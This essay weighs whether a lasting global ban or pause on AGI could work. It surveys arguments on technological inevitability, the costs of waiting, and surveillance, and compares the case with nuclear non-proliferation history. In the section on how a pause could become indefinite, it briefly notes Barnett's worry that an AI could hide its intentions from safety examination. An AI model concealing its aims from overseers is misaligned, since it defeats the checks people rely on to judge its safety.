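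Maas's undercounting argument is right, but it can't settle how often restraint succeeds. That would also require counting the technologies that people tried to stop but that spread anyway, and a list of abandoned projects leaves those out. Such a list does refute the claim, which AI developers often make, that people build everything they can.

### Restraint without an agreement

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, also disputes this claim, arguing that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. If such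 demand can go unmet for decades, the demand for AGI may not be irresistible either.

Grace also thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every party is tempted to break. Billions of people can behave the same way because of good information or stigma. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand without enforcement, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street because it would seem odd, even though many people think it looks better. If AGI would probably kill whoever built it, telling potential builders so might be enough to stop them.

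A simple game shows how a country's choice to build AI can depend on the risk of disaster and on what its rival does. Suppose that building costs a country 1 unit, that a country which builds alone takes 10 units from its rival, and that any building carries a probability *p* of a disaster in which each side loses 10 units instead. If the rival stays out, building is worth 9 − 20*p* on average and staying out is worth 0, so building is worse once *p* passes 45 percent. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10*p* and staying out is worth −10, so building is better until *p* reaches 90 percent. Between those two figures, each country does best by copying the other, as in Carlsmith's model.

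Grace works through the case where *p* is 50 percent and stresses that the numbers are invented. They also make building look too attractive, because extinction is surely worse than losing a contest. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 10, building alone would stop being worthwhile at a risk of just under 1 percent. Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Leaders who believed that figure, and valued survival accordingly, would have good reason to hold back if they expected their rivals to do so. The difficulty is getting them to believe it. Grace is more hopeful about that than most, partly because of conversations with taxi drivers and a makeup artist.

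### Who would have made the money

Korzekwa points out the biggest weakness of the AI Impacts cases, which is that the people who could have pursued these technologies would not have received most of the benefit. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Heninger estimates that a large country doing it alone would gain a net of around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth as much. A coastal city could protect itself as cheaply by building levees, and an oil company would risk a boycott for a marginal gain. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by releasing them two months earlier.

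So these cases mostly show people declining to pay for a public good, which is much more familiar than people turning down large profits. AI companies, by contrast, can charge for what they make, and their revenues are already large. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which favours a worldwide halt, concedes that the short-term benefits in past cases were often modest, while AI will probably be extremely useful to armies as well as businesses before its development has to stop.

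Heninger replied to this in 2023 that policymakers do not *know* that AGI would bring enormous wealth. They know only that somebody is telling them so, and the promoters of every new technology say much the same. This was a good reply when AI was mostly promises. It is much weaker now that governments can see the revenue, though the wealth expected from AGI itself is still a forecast.

The nuclear case holds up best against this objection, because the rules stopped cheaper reactors that would have saved American electricity buyers a significant amount of money. But the savings would have been only about 4 percent of the country's spending on electricity.

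### When one violation is too many

Two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents nine plants out of ten prevents most of the harm. Korzekwa warns that AI may be different. If a single powerful system could endanger the whole world, regulation as successful as nuclear regulation would still fail. Italy's decision to go without reactors keeps most of its value even though France has them, but one uncontrolled AGI in France would make everyone else's restraint pointless. Inspection would also be harder, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

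Heninger replies that rule-breakers rarely lead innovation. Most innovation in an industry comes from one or a few cities, which need investors, skilled people and the prospect of legal profit. When regulation destroys an industry in those cities, it usually does not reappear abroad. During the pandemic, Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved vaccines before the West did, but those vaccines were less effective. Countries find it much easier to copy a technology that exists than to invent one, so preventing an invention is easier than preventing its spread.

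This is the best argument in the essay, and it suits AGI better than most technologies because nobody has built AGI yet. Ordinary regulation might keep AGI from being invented, but it would be a poor way to contain AGI afterwards. Heninger admits that researchers can do AI work remotely and that anyone can copy a finished system as software. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes gathering large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and leaving existing models in use. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, the monitors would have to check which models were being run as well as trained, and to cover even small clusters that could run the dangerous ones.

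### The fifty-year limit

Heninger does not claim that laws and norms could stop a technology forever. Most of the evidence concerns halts of about fifty years, which Heninger considers useful for thinking about a hundred years but nearly useless for a thousand. Even fifty years is near the top of the range. The taboo on geoengineering papers lasted 32 years from the first proposal, and American reactor building barely resumed after 35.

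For longer periods, Heninger relies on a theory of institutions in which people build one that lasts a generation and then convince the next generation that it is worth keeping. If they fail to convince the next generation, no amount of force can preserve the institution, because even a police state needs an elite that believes in it. If a generation lasts 25 years, a 50-year ban must survive two of these handovers and a 1,000-year ban must survive forty. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of success, the 50-year ban would have a 90 percent chance of surviving and the 1,000-year ban about 13 percent.

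## The view that a lasting ban would fail, or cost too much to keep

Heninger expects a ban on AGI to end when some later generation stops believing in it. Others think it would fail much sooner, because anyone who broke it could become rich and powerful. Some fear instead that a ban would last, either because a government strong enough to enforce it would itself be a disaster or because the ban would deny billions of people the cures and wealth AGI could bring. These objections partly conflict. For example, if nobody can stop AGI, a ban won't deprive people of its benefits for centuries.

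### Whether AGI is inevitable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If this is true and AGI is possible, a ban on AGI alone could not last forever while other science continued. But the conjecture doesn't specify a timescale, so it is consistent with a ban that lasts two thousand years before collapsing.

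*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the bolder claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. The three wrote it on behalf of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare technological development to a stream running down into a valley, and think people can only delay it.

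Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. The Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet they too had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

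Independent invention shows that stopping one inventor achieves little. If Bell had given up, Gray's telephone would have been ready the same day. But such cases don't show what would happen if a government stopped everyone, since nobody was trying to stop Bell or Gray, and both could draw on the same physics and suppliers. A ban on AGI research would try to remove those shared conditions.

The Aztec example supports the opposite view on timing. In 1519 the Aztecs had no iron tools, which people in the Near East had been making for more than two thousand years, and they put wheels on figurines but not on carts. Weavers, as Maas pointed out, went five thousand years without the flying shuttle. Even if every society eventually develops the same technologies, the order and timing can vary by centuries, and a lasting ban is meant to gain that much time. The order can matter as much as the delay.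 Bostrom (2019) observes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, people are safer when the protective ones arrive before the destructive ones.

Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about why some technologies are easy to restrict. Countries could do without nuclear power because coal and gas do nearly the same job at nearly the same price. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite efforts to limit their spread. On this view, the fair comparison with AGI is a technology that gives its owner a quick and overwhelming advantage. Human cloning is a poor comparison because it would take decades or centuries to pay off. The argument fits the AI Impacts cases, in which the people who held back had little to gain by going ahead.

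However, most of Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed restraint concern a technology that already existed. Catholic monarchies censored printers, Britain forbade the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case there was a working version to copy or smuggle, so the examples don't address Heninger's argument about preventing an invention. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible but don't say how long it could last.

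Some critics reject the determinism itself. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can deliberately advance some technologies ahead of others. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument leaves out agency. Humanity is poorly coordinated now but seems to be getting better at acting on purpose, and a civilization that acted on purpose could choose which inventions to develop and in what order. Dath ilan is an imagined example of such a civilization. If Kulveit is right, the record of uncoordinated societies is weak evidence about what a coordinated one could do, though it is the only record available.

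Barnett and colleagues recommend hurrying towards full automation, which they believe is both good and inevitable. They end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. *Water Above the Ocean* defends a milder determinism but disputes the claim that full automation is good. It points out that a government which no longer needs its citizens' labour may have little reason to treat them well.

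### How a pause could become indefinite

Two years before the Mechanize essay, Barnett argued against a long ban in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) and put the chance of one at between 10 and 50 percent. The estimate covers legal restrictions that have no predictable end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a free market. "Advanced AI" here means a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of thought. A ban that delayed such systems by eleven years and then collapsed would count, so the estimate is of little help in judging whether a ban could last for centuries. It is also compatible with the later essay, which allows for delay.

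Barnett describes three routes to a lasting ban. Governments could write it into law from the start, out of fear, as many did with human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a permanent phase-out. Or regulators could tighten their rules until building AGI was legal in name only, as they did with American reactors.

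Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default. If companies had to prove their systems safe, they might fail for decades, because an AI could hide its intentions even from close examination. Computing would keep getting cheaper during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The longer the pause lasted, the bigger the jump would be, and the more reluctant governments would become to allow it. People who wanted to protect their jobs would also campaign to keep the pause.

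*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how a pause could be extended again and again. If the people who decide when to end it are usually neither very old nor very ill, they can wait a few more decades at little personal risk, so they do. By then, a new group of fairly healthy people is in charge and has the same reason to delay. Bostrom thinks competition between countries or companies would probably prevent this, but a single world authority would face no competition.

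### Tax havens and police states

Barnett doubts that the present system of independent states could keep a ban for more than a few decades, and compares the problem to abolishing tax havens. Governments would collectively like to tax capital, but any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the rest, so tax havens have survived repeated attempts to abolish them. A country that built AGI while others abstained would gain much more than a tax haven does, and Barnett suggests that within a decade it might be richer than the rest of the world combined.

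A ban that could resist this temptation would probably need a world government, and creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join. As training became cheaper, the government would also have to watch individuals. Progress in algorithms comes largely from small teams and published papers, so stopping it would mean policing what most democracies regard as free speech. Barnett tentatively concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to make a ban last beyond a few decades. Its institutions would be close to those Yudkowsky gave dath ilan, except that dath ilan's have popular consent. Barnett also expects the damage to outlast the ban, noting that East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do.

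The temptation to break the ban depends on how dangerous governments believe AGI is, as in Carlsmith's and Grace's models. Barnett thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and expects most advanced AIs to be more ethical than most people. If governments agree, rightly or wrongly, the tax-haven comparison holds.

Barnett is unsure whether a brief pause would help, opposes an indefinite one, and prefers compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems. Barnett agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but does not think anyone has produced good enough evidence that such a catastrophe is imminent.

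Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, opposes short pauses as well as lasting ones, and recommends against lobbying governments for any moratorium. Belrose argues that countries are unlikely to agree on a global pause, because each could gain a great deal by staying out or cheating. If they did agree, the world government that enforced the pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny, which Belrose counts as an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's future. A more realistic pause, covering only some countries, would drive research underground or to places with looser rules. It would also confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. This last objection is now much weaker, because a pause that began today would leave researchers with far stronger models to study.

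One commenter on Barnett's essay thought the fear of tyranny was exaggerated, because people and states would abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. This shows that harsh governments are common and can last, but none has ever governed the whole world. The commenter's point seems right for democracies, but it offers little comfort to supporters of a ban, because it assumes that the ban would fail before it led to tyranny.

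### When everyone would need watching

Barnett illustrates the police state with Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery.

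The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

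A black ball would require extreme surveillance only if it let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, the knowledge had spread, the materials were too common to withdraw, and some people could not be deterred by any punishment. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one in a million people are like this, which would be over 8,000 worldwide. The authorities would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. An AI would check the recordings continuously and alert officers to anything suspicious. If the materials were scarce, guards could protect those instead. If the danger came from states, watching citizens would not be enough, and the world would need stronger global government.

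AGI meets these conditions only in part. As long as training one takes a data centre full of scarce chips, inspectors can watch the chips and leave most people alone. There is a case for something like freedom tags only once ordinary computers are enough. In one respect AGI is worse than the easy bomb, because ordinary companies with no wish to destroy anything would build it for profit if they thought the risk was small. But the people who run these companies fear prison and bankruptcy, so the police could deter most of them without watching everyone all the time.

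Bostrom does not call for any of this surveillance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false, and he leaves other writers to discuss the drawbacks of surveillance and world government. He considers giving up technology in general exceedingly unpromising, and believes it would sacrifice so much that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up especially dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. A ban on AGI alone would be a limited restriction of this kind, though far bigger than his examples.

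### What waiting costs people now alive

About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and ageing. Bostrom thinks superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could cure nearly all of these conditions. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a well-behaved superintelligence might help control. A delay hurts the poor and the sick most, since they have less to lose if things go badly and may not live to see the benefits.

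Bostrom's model begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

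The 97 percent figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Next, he allows people to wait while researchers make the launch safer. Each year of waiting reduces the risk by a fixed proportion, but some people die of other causes. The wait that gives the highest life expectancy is

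(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of an immediate launch, *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose that an immediate launch has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Bostrom's answer is to wait 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, and another year's work would remove just under two percentage points, which no longer makes up for the 2.5 percent of people who would die during that year. The table applies the same assumptions to other waits.

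| Wait before launch | Chance the launch kills everyone | People now alive who survive the wait | Average further years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 429 |
| 300 years | almost 0 | 0.06% | 41 |
| Never launch | none | none | 40 |

In the model, a fifty-year ban is worse for people now alive than an immediate launch with a 50% chance of extinction, and a three-century ban is hardly different from never building AGI. The model applies the same constant death rate to everyone, so a few people survive impossibly long waits.

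Lower risks justify much shorter waits. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5 percent it is best not to wait at all. But the results depend heavily on assumptions about which reasonable people disagree. When the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work cuts it by only 0.1 percent a year, Bostrom finds that people should launch immediately. If they also value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, they should wait 142 years, even though nearly all of them would be dead by then. If life after AGI is also twice as good as life before it, they should again launch immediately.

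In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have an actual AGI to study. On that assumption, the best pause is usually short and comes after someone has built AGI but before they fully deploy it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Real pauses could start too early, move the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. He thinks a pause is most likely to become permanent under a tightly enforced global ban, because development could not continue anywhere.

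### Ten million years or nine

Bostrom once reached a very different answer. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counts everyone who might ever live, including the enormous populations that could settle other galaxies. Because galaxies last for billions of years, even a very long delay would waste only a small fraction of that potential, while extinction would waste all of it. By this reasoning, reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, and a three-century ban on AGI would waste very little.

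The two papers are consistent because Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the new one. They differ over whose interests to count, and better forecasts about AI would not settle that question.

The philosopher Toby Ord's proposal of a "long reflection" is closer to the older paper. Humanity would first make itself reasonably safe, then spend a long time working out what it ultimately wants before doing anything irreversible. Barnett counts building AGI among the steps that would have to wait, and reports that another philosopher, William MacAskill, suggested the reflection might last a million years.

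Barnett objects that *Astronomical Waste* treats existing people as replaceable and assumes that a civilization a million years from now would be as valuable as one we might build this century. If human values are so fragile that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, a million years of cultural and biological change might ruin it too. This is a good objection to waiting a million years, but a much weaker one to waiting two or three centuries, because values would change far less in that time.

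The long view also offers weaker support for an indefinite ban than it seems to, because it justifies delaying AGI but not abandoning it. Suppose a ban lowered the risk of extinction from AGI by five percentage points but had a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. If people could never settle other galaxies without AGI, the ban would, on average, lose more of the future than it saved. Nobody has shown that settling them requires AGI, but supporters of a very long ban need some reason to think it would end.

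Even on the long view, the best delay may be shorter than *Astronomical Waste* suggests, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the best time to launch AGI is when the gain in humanity's chances from another year of safety work no longer exceeds the loss from another year of those dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

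### How much narrower AI could provide

All these estimates of what people would lose by waiting assume that they would go without most of AGI's benefits until it arrived. Much of the benefit might come from narrower AI, such as systems that design drugs or predict epidemics but cannot run a company or improve themselves. A ban on AGI could still allow these systems, and each disease they helped cure would reduce what people lose by keeping the ban.

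Bostrom writes that it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, since most of them could still expect to be alive. He doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce deaths so quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI that assists people will lose out to AI that replaces them, because someone has to be in the room to use a better vacuum cleaner, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms. That explains why companies would prefer full automation, but a law could forbid it. Such a law would be hard to draft, because general-purpose models now do much of the useful work.

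Narrower AI could lengthen the best wait by improving medicine, and Bostrom's formula gives a rough estimate of how much. With the same 50 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly improvement, doubling the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80 raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 15. If medicine without AGI could give people 400 more years, the best wait would still be only about 32 years, because by then safety work would have removed nearly all the risk. Narrower AI could therefore make a ban of a few decades much easier to justify to people now alive. A ban of centuries would be justifiable to them only if safety research were far slower than assumed here, or if they cared a great deal about people not yet born.

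## Why most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up

Most countries never tried to build nuclear weapons, and most of those that considered it ended up without them, although Barnett and colleagues use nuclear weapons as an example of a technology too powerful to restrain easily. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, so nine states have them now and 22 of the 31 do not.

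Some of these states had little choice. Israeli aircraft destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and international inspectors took apart the rest of Iraq's programme after its defeat in 1991. Iran has lost most of its enrichment plants to bombing and may yet build a weapon. But most of the others stopped without being attacked, and several were rich, technically advanced and afraid of their neighbours. They are among the best examples of governments refusing a technology they wanted and could have had.

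### Why the counts differ

Any count of nuclear programmes depends on how much interest qualifies as one. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's work, classes a country as considering nuclear weapons when its leaders explore whether to try for them. A country pursues them when it has an active programme to acquire them, or to become able to build them at short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear explosive it can deliver. A test is neither necessary nor sufficient for possession. Israel counts as possessing nuclear weapons although it has never announced a test, while India exploded a device in 1974, years before it had a weapon its air force could use.

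Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and later sent them to Russia. Our World in Data leaves these three states out of its count of those that gave up nuclear weapons because they never had operational control of them.

Starting dates are also disputed. The dataset *nuclearWeaponStates* dates the American programme from its official authorization in January 1942, but it could also be dated from August 1939, when Albert Einstein's letter warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. Another published summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, and Maas's count goes as high as 38. Governments also hide these programmes and have good reason to deny them afterwards, so some may be missing from every list. The main result still holds, because on any of these counts most of the states involved have no bomb.

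President Kennedy told reporters in 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and there are nine today.

The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine is a poor measure of how well policy worked. Kennedy was defending his effort to ban nuclear tests, and his numbers described what might happen if it failed. He had good reason to make failure sound bad, and a warning is less likely to come true if it persuades people to act. PBS credits the treaties that followed Kennedy's test ban with helping to keep the number at nine. That is plausible, but states had several other reasons to stop, and the most important of the treaties came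 only in 1968.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 members. The five that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to build or accept nuclear weapons, and in return they may have civilian nuclear technology. India has always called this arrangement discriminatory and never joined. Pakistan and Israel never joined either.

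Inspectors can check the promise because the material for a bomb is very hard to make. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and a weapon normally needs about 90 percent. Raising that share, called enrichment, takes thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Engineers must separate it chemically from the intensely radioactive spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Either route requires plants that are expensive, distinctive and difficult to hide.

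Each member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They assume that a first bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. They visit often enough to notice a loss of that size before anyone could turn the material into a weapon, which for highly enriched uranium means every month.

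At first the inspectors mainly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 war, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had run a large secret enrichment programme alongside the sites it let them visit. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take dust swabs, which laboratories can test for traces of enriched uranium. Governments that export nuclear equipment had already begun to coordinate their restrictions after India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor supplied by Canada.

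Any member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, without the others' consent, if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty also had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to continue it. They made it indefinite only in 1995, after a generation of experience had persuaded governments that it was worth keeping. Heninger thinks lasting institutions survive in this way.

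### Sweden puts off a decision

Sweden began nuclear weapons research in 1945. It was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, and it had its own uranium. In 1954 the supreme commander of its armed forces argued publicly for nuclear weapons, which officers wanted to use against an invading fleet. Engineers planned to make plutonium in reactors that ran on unenriched Swedish uranium, so the country would need no foreign fuel.

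Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb. The party's women's federation campaigned against it, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had leaned towards it, feared that a decision either way would split the party. In the late 1950s the government compromised by putting off the decision and letting scientists study how to protect the country against nuclear attack, which also taught them a lot about nuclear weapons.

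The delay helped the opponents. Public opinion turned against the bomb, and officers realized that it would use up money they wanted for aircraft and conventional forces. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research over the next few years. The United States also influenced the decision. It discouraged the project and offered cheap reactor fuel, and Swedish planners expected some American help in a war with the Soviet Union. But nobody forced Sweden to stop. The government had postponed the decision until few people still wanted the bomb, much as Barnett expects a temporary pause on AI to continue by default.

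### Taiwan stops twice

Taiwan's government started a weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, the same type India used for its bomb, and began work on reprocessing. In 1976 the United States got Taiwan to promise not to reprocess fuel, and American officials soon had the reprocessing laboratory dismantled.

Despite the promise, Taiwanese scientists resumed secret work in the 1980s, but one of the programme's senior officials, Chang Hsien-yi, was working for the CIA. He fled to the United States in January 1988 with his family and evidence of the programme. American officials then pressed Taiwan's new president to close the reactor permanently, and he agreed.

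Taiwan could hardly refuse American demands to stop, because it depended on the United States for weapons and for the fuel in its nuclear power plants, which supplied about half of its electricity in the mid-1980s. The United States applied similar pressure to South Korea, which cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in 1976. In both places the pressure worked because a powerful ally could take away something the government needed more than the bomb. In Taiwan it also depended on a well-placed spy, and the first success there, which might have seemed permanent, lasted about ten years.

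### South Africa dismantles its bombs

South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its white-minority government was fighting a war in Angola against forces backed by the Soviet Union and Cuba, and few countries would help it. In 1977 Soviet satellites spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and foreign protests stopped the test, but South Africa kept working on the weapons. By 1989 it had six bombs and part of a seventh. The government planned to reveal them to Western leaders in a crisis, hoping to frighten them into helping.

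F. W. de Klerk became president that year and ordered the bombs destroyed. Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Many people also suspect that de Klerk did not want a future black-majority government to inherit the weapons. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, after taking the bombs apart, but de Klerk did not tell the public until 1993 that they had existed. IAEA inspectors then compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

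Even a finished weapon can lose its value to its owner. South Africa's government had wanted the bomb for protection in a particular war and had little use for one when the war ended. But AGI would have many uses in peacetime, so peace alone would not remove the reason to build it. South Africa could also convince inspectors because each bomb contained tens of kilograms of metal that they could weigh. Inspectors would find it much harder to establish that a government had deleted every copy of an AI model.

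### Libya makes a deal

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya belonged to the NPT while secretly trying to build a bomb. Starting in the 1990s, it bought centrifuges and eventually a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, Libyan officials opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October, the Americans and their allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi renounced the programme. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive equipment the next month, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions during 2004.

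People still disagree about why Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear weapons program. Talks on ending it began in the same month that the United States invaded Iraq, but Libya had been trying to escape sanctions since the 1990s. Libya also had little to give up, because its engineers had assembled only a few small groups of centrifuges and were far from building a bomb.

In 2011 NATO aircraft supported a rebellion against Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government said at the time that the nuclear deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. A half-built programme might not have protected Gaddafi, but his death makes it much harder to offer other states the same bargain. Ukraine's experience has had a similar effect. The country gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in return for assurances that Russia and others would respect its borders, and Russia invaded twenty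 years later.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil had military governments, unfinished enrichment projects and no intention of joining the NPT. Historians dispute whether either country ever decided to build a bomb, but each worried that the other might. After civilians returned to power, the two presidents visited each other's secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1990 Brazil's president publicly closed a deep shaft that the air force had dug, apparently for nuclear tests.

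The following year the two countries created a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. They also agreed to IAEA inspections, and both joined the NPT later in the 1990s. The rivals built trust through visits before they signed anything binding, and each could rely on its own experts instead of an international body it distrusted. This is probably the most encouraging case for a future agreement between the United States and China. But Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, and neither was giving up a lead in a race that it believed would decide its future.

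### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the IAEA asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

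The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea again announced its withdrawal and claimed it had only one day of notice left, because it had served the rest in 1993. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

Inspectors caught North Korea fourteen years before its first nuclear test, but other governments had no response they were willing to carry out. A war could have destroyed Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea also depended very little on the countries threatening it, so sanctions had much less force than they had against Taiwan.

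### Whether the treaty changed anyone's mind

Historical cases like these are easy to cherry-pick, so political scientists have also compared all states statistically. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) followed about 150 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated what made them more likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. States with long-running rivalries and frequent military disputes were more likely to seek the bomb, while states that a great power had committed to defend were less likely to. Wealth and industry also mattered, because poor countries could not afford a programme.

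Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) analysed whether states started nuclear weapons programmes separately from whether they possessed weapons. They found that NPT members were less likely to start programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide.

The finding about members is hard to interpret because states that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign a treaty against them. Suppose 150 states don't want nuclear weapons and 20 do. If only the 150 sign, no member will start a programme, and the treaty will appear fully effective even though it changed no state's decision.

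Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this. They used each state's record on many other treaties to estimate how willing it was to join treaties in general, then compared NPT members with non-members that had seemed about as likely to join. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters. The correction is incomplete, though, since a government that usually joins treaties may stay out of the NPT because it plans to build a bomb.

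The treaty's record with dishonest members gives some further evidence that it helped. Iraq, Iran, Libya, Syria and North Korea all did secret nuclear work while they were members, and only North Korea has obtained a weapon. Membership legally obliged the others to accept inspectors and gave their opponents a legal reason to punish them. But the punishment was often bombing, which depended on the opponents' military power rather than on the treaty.

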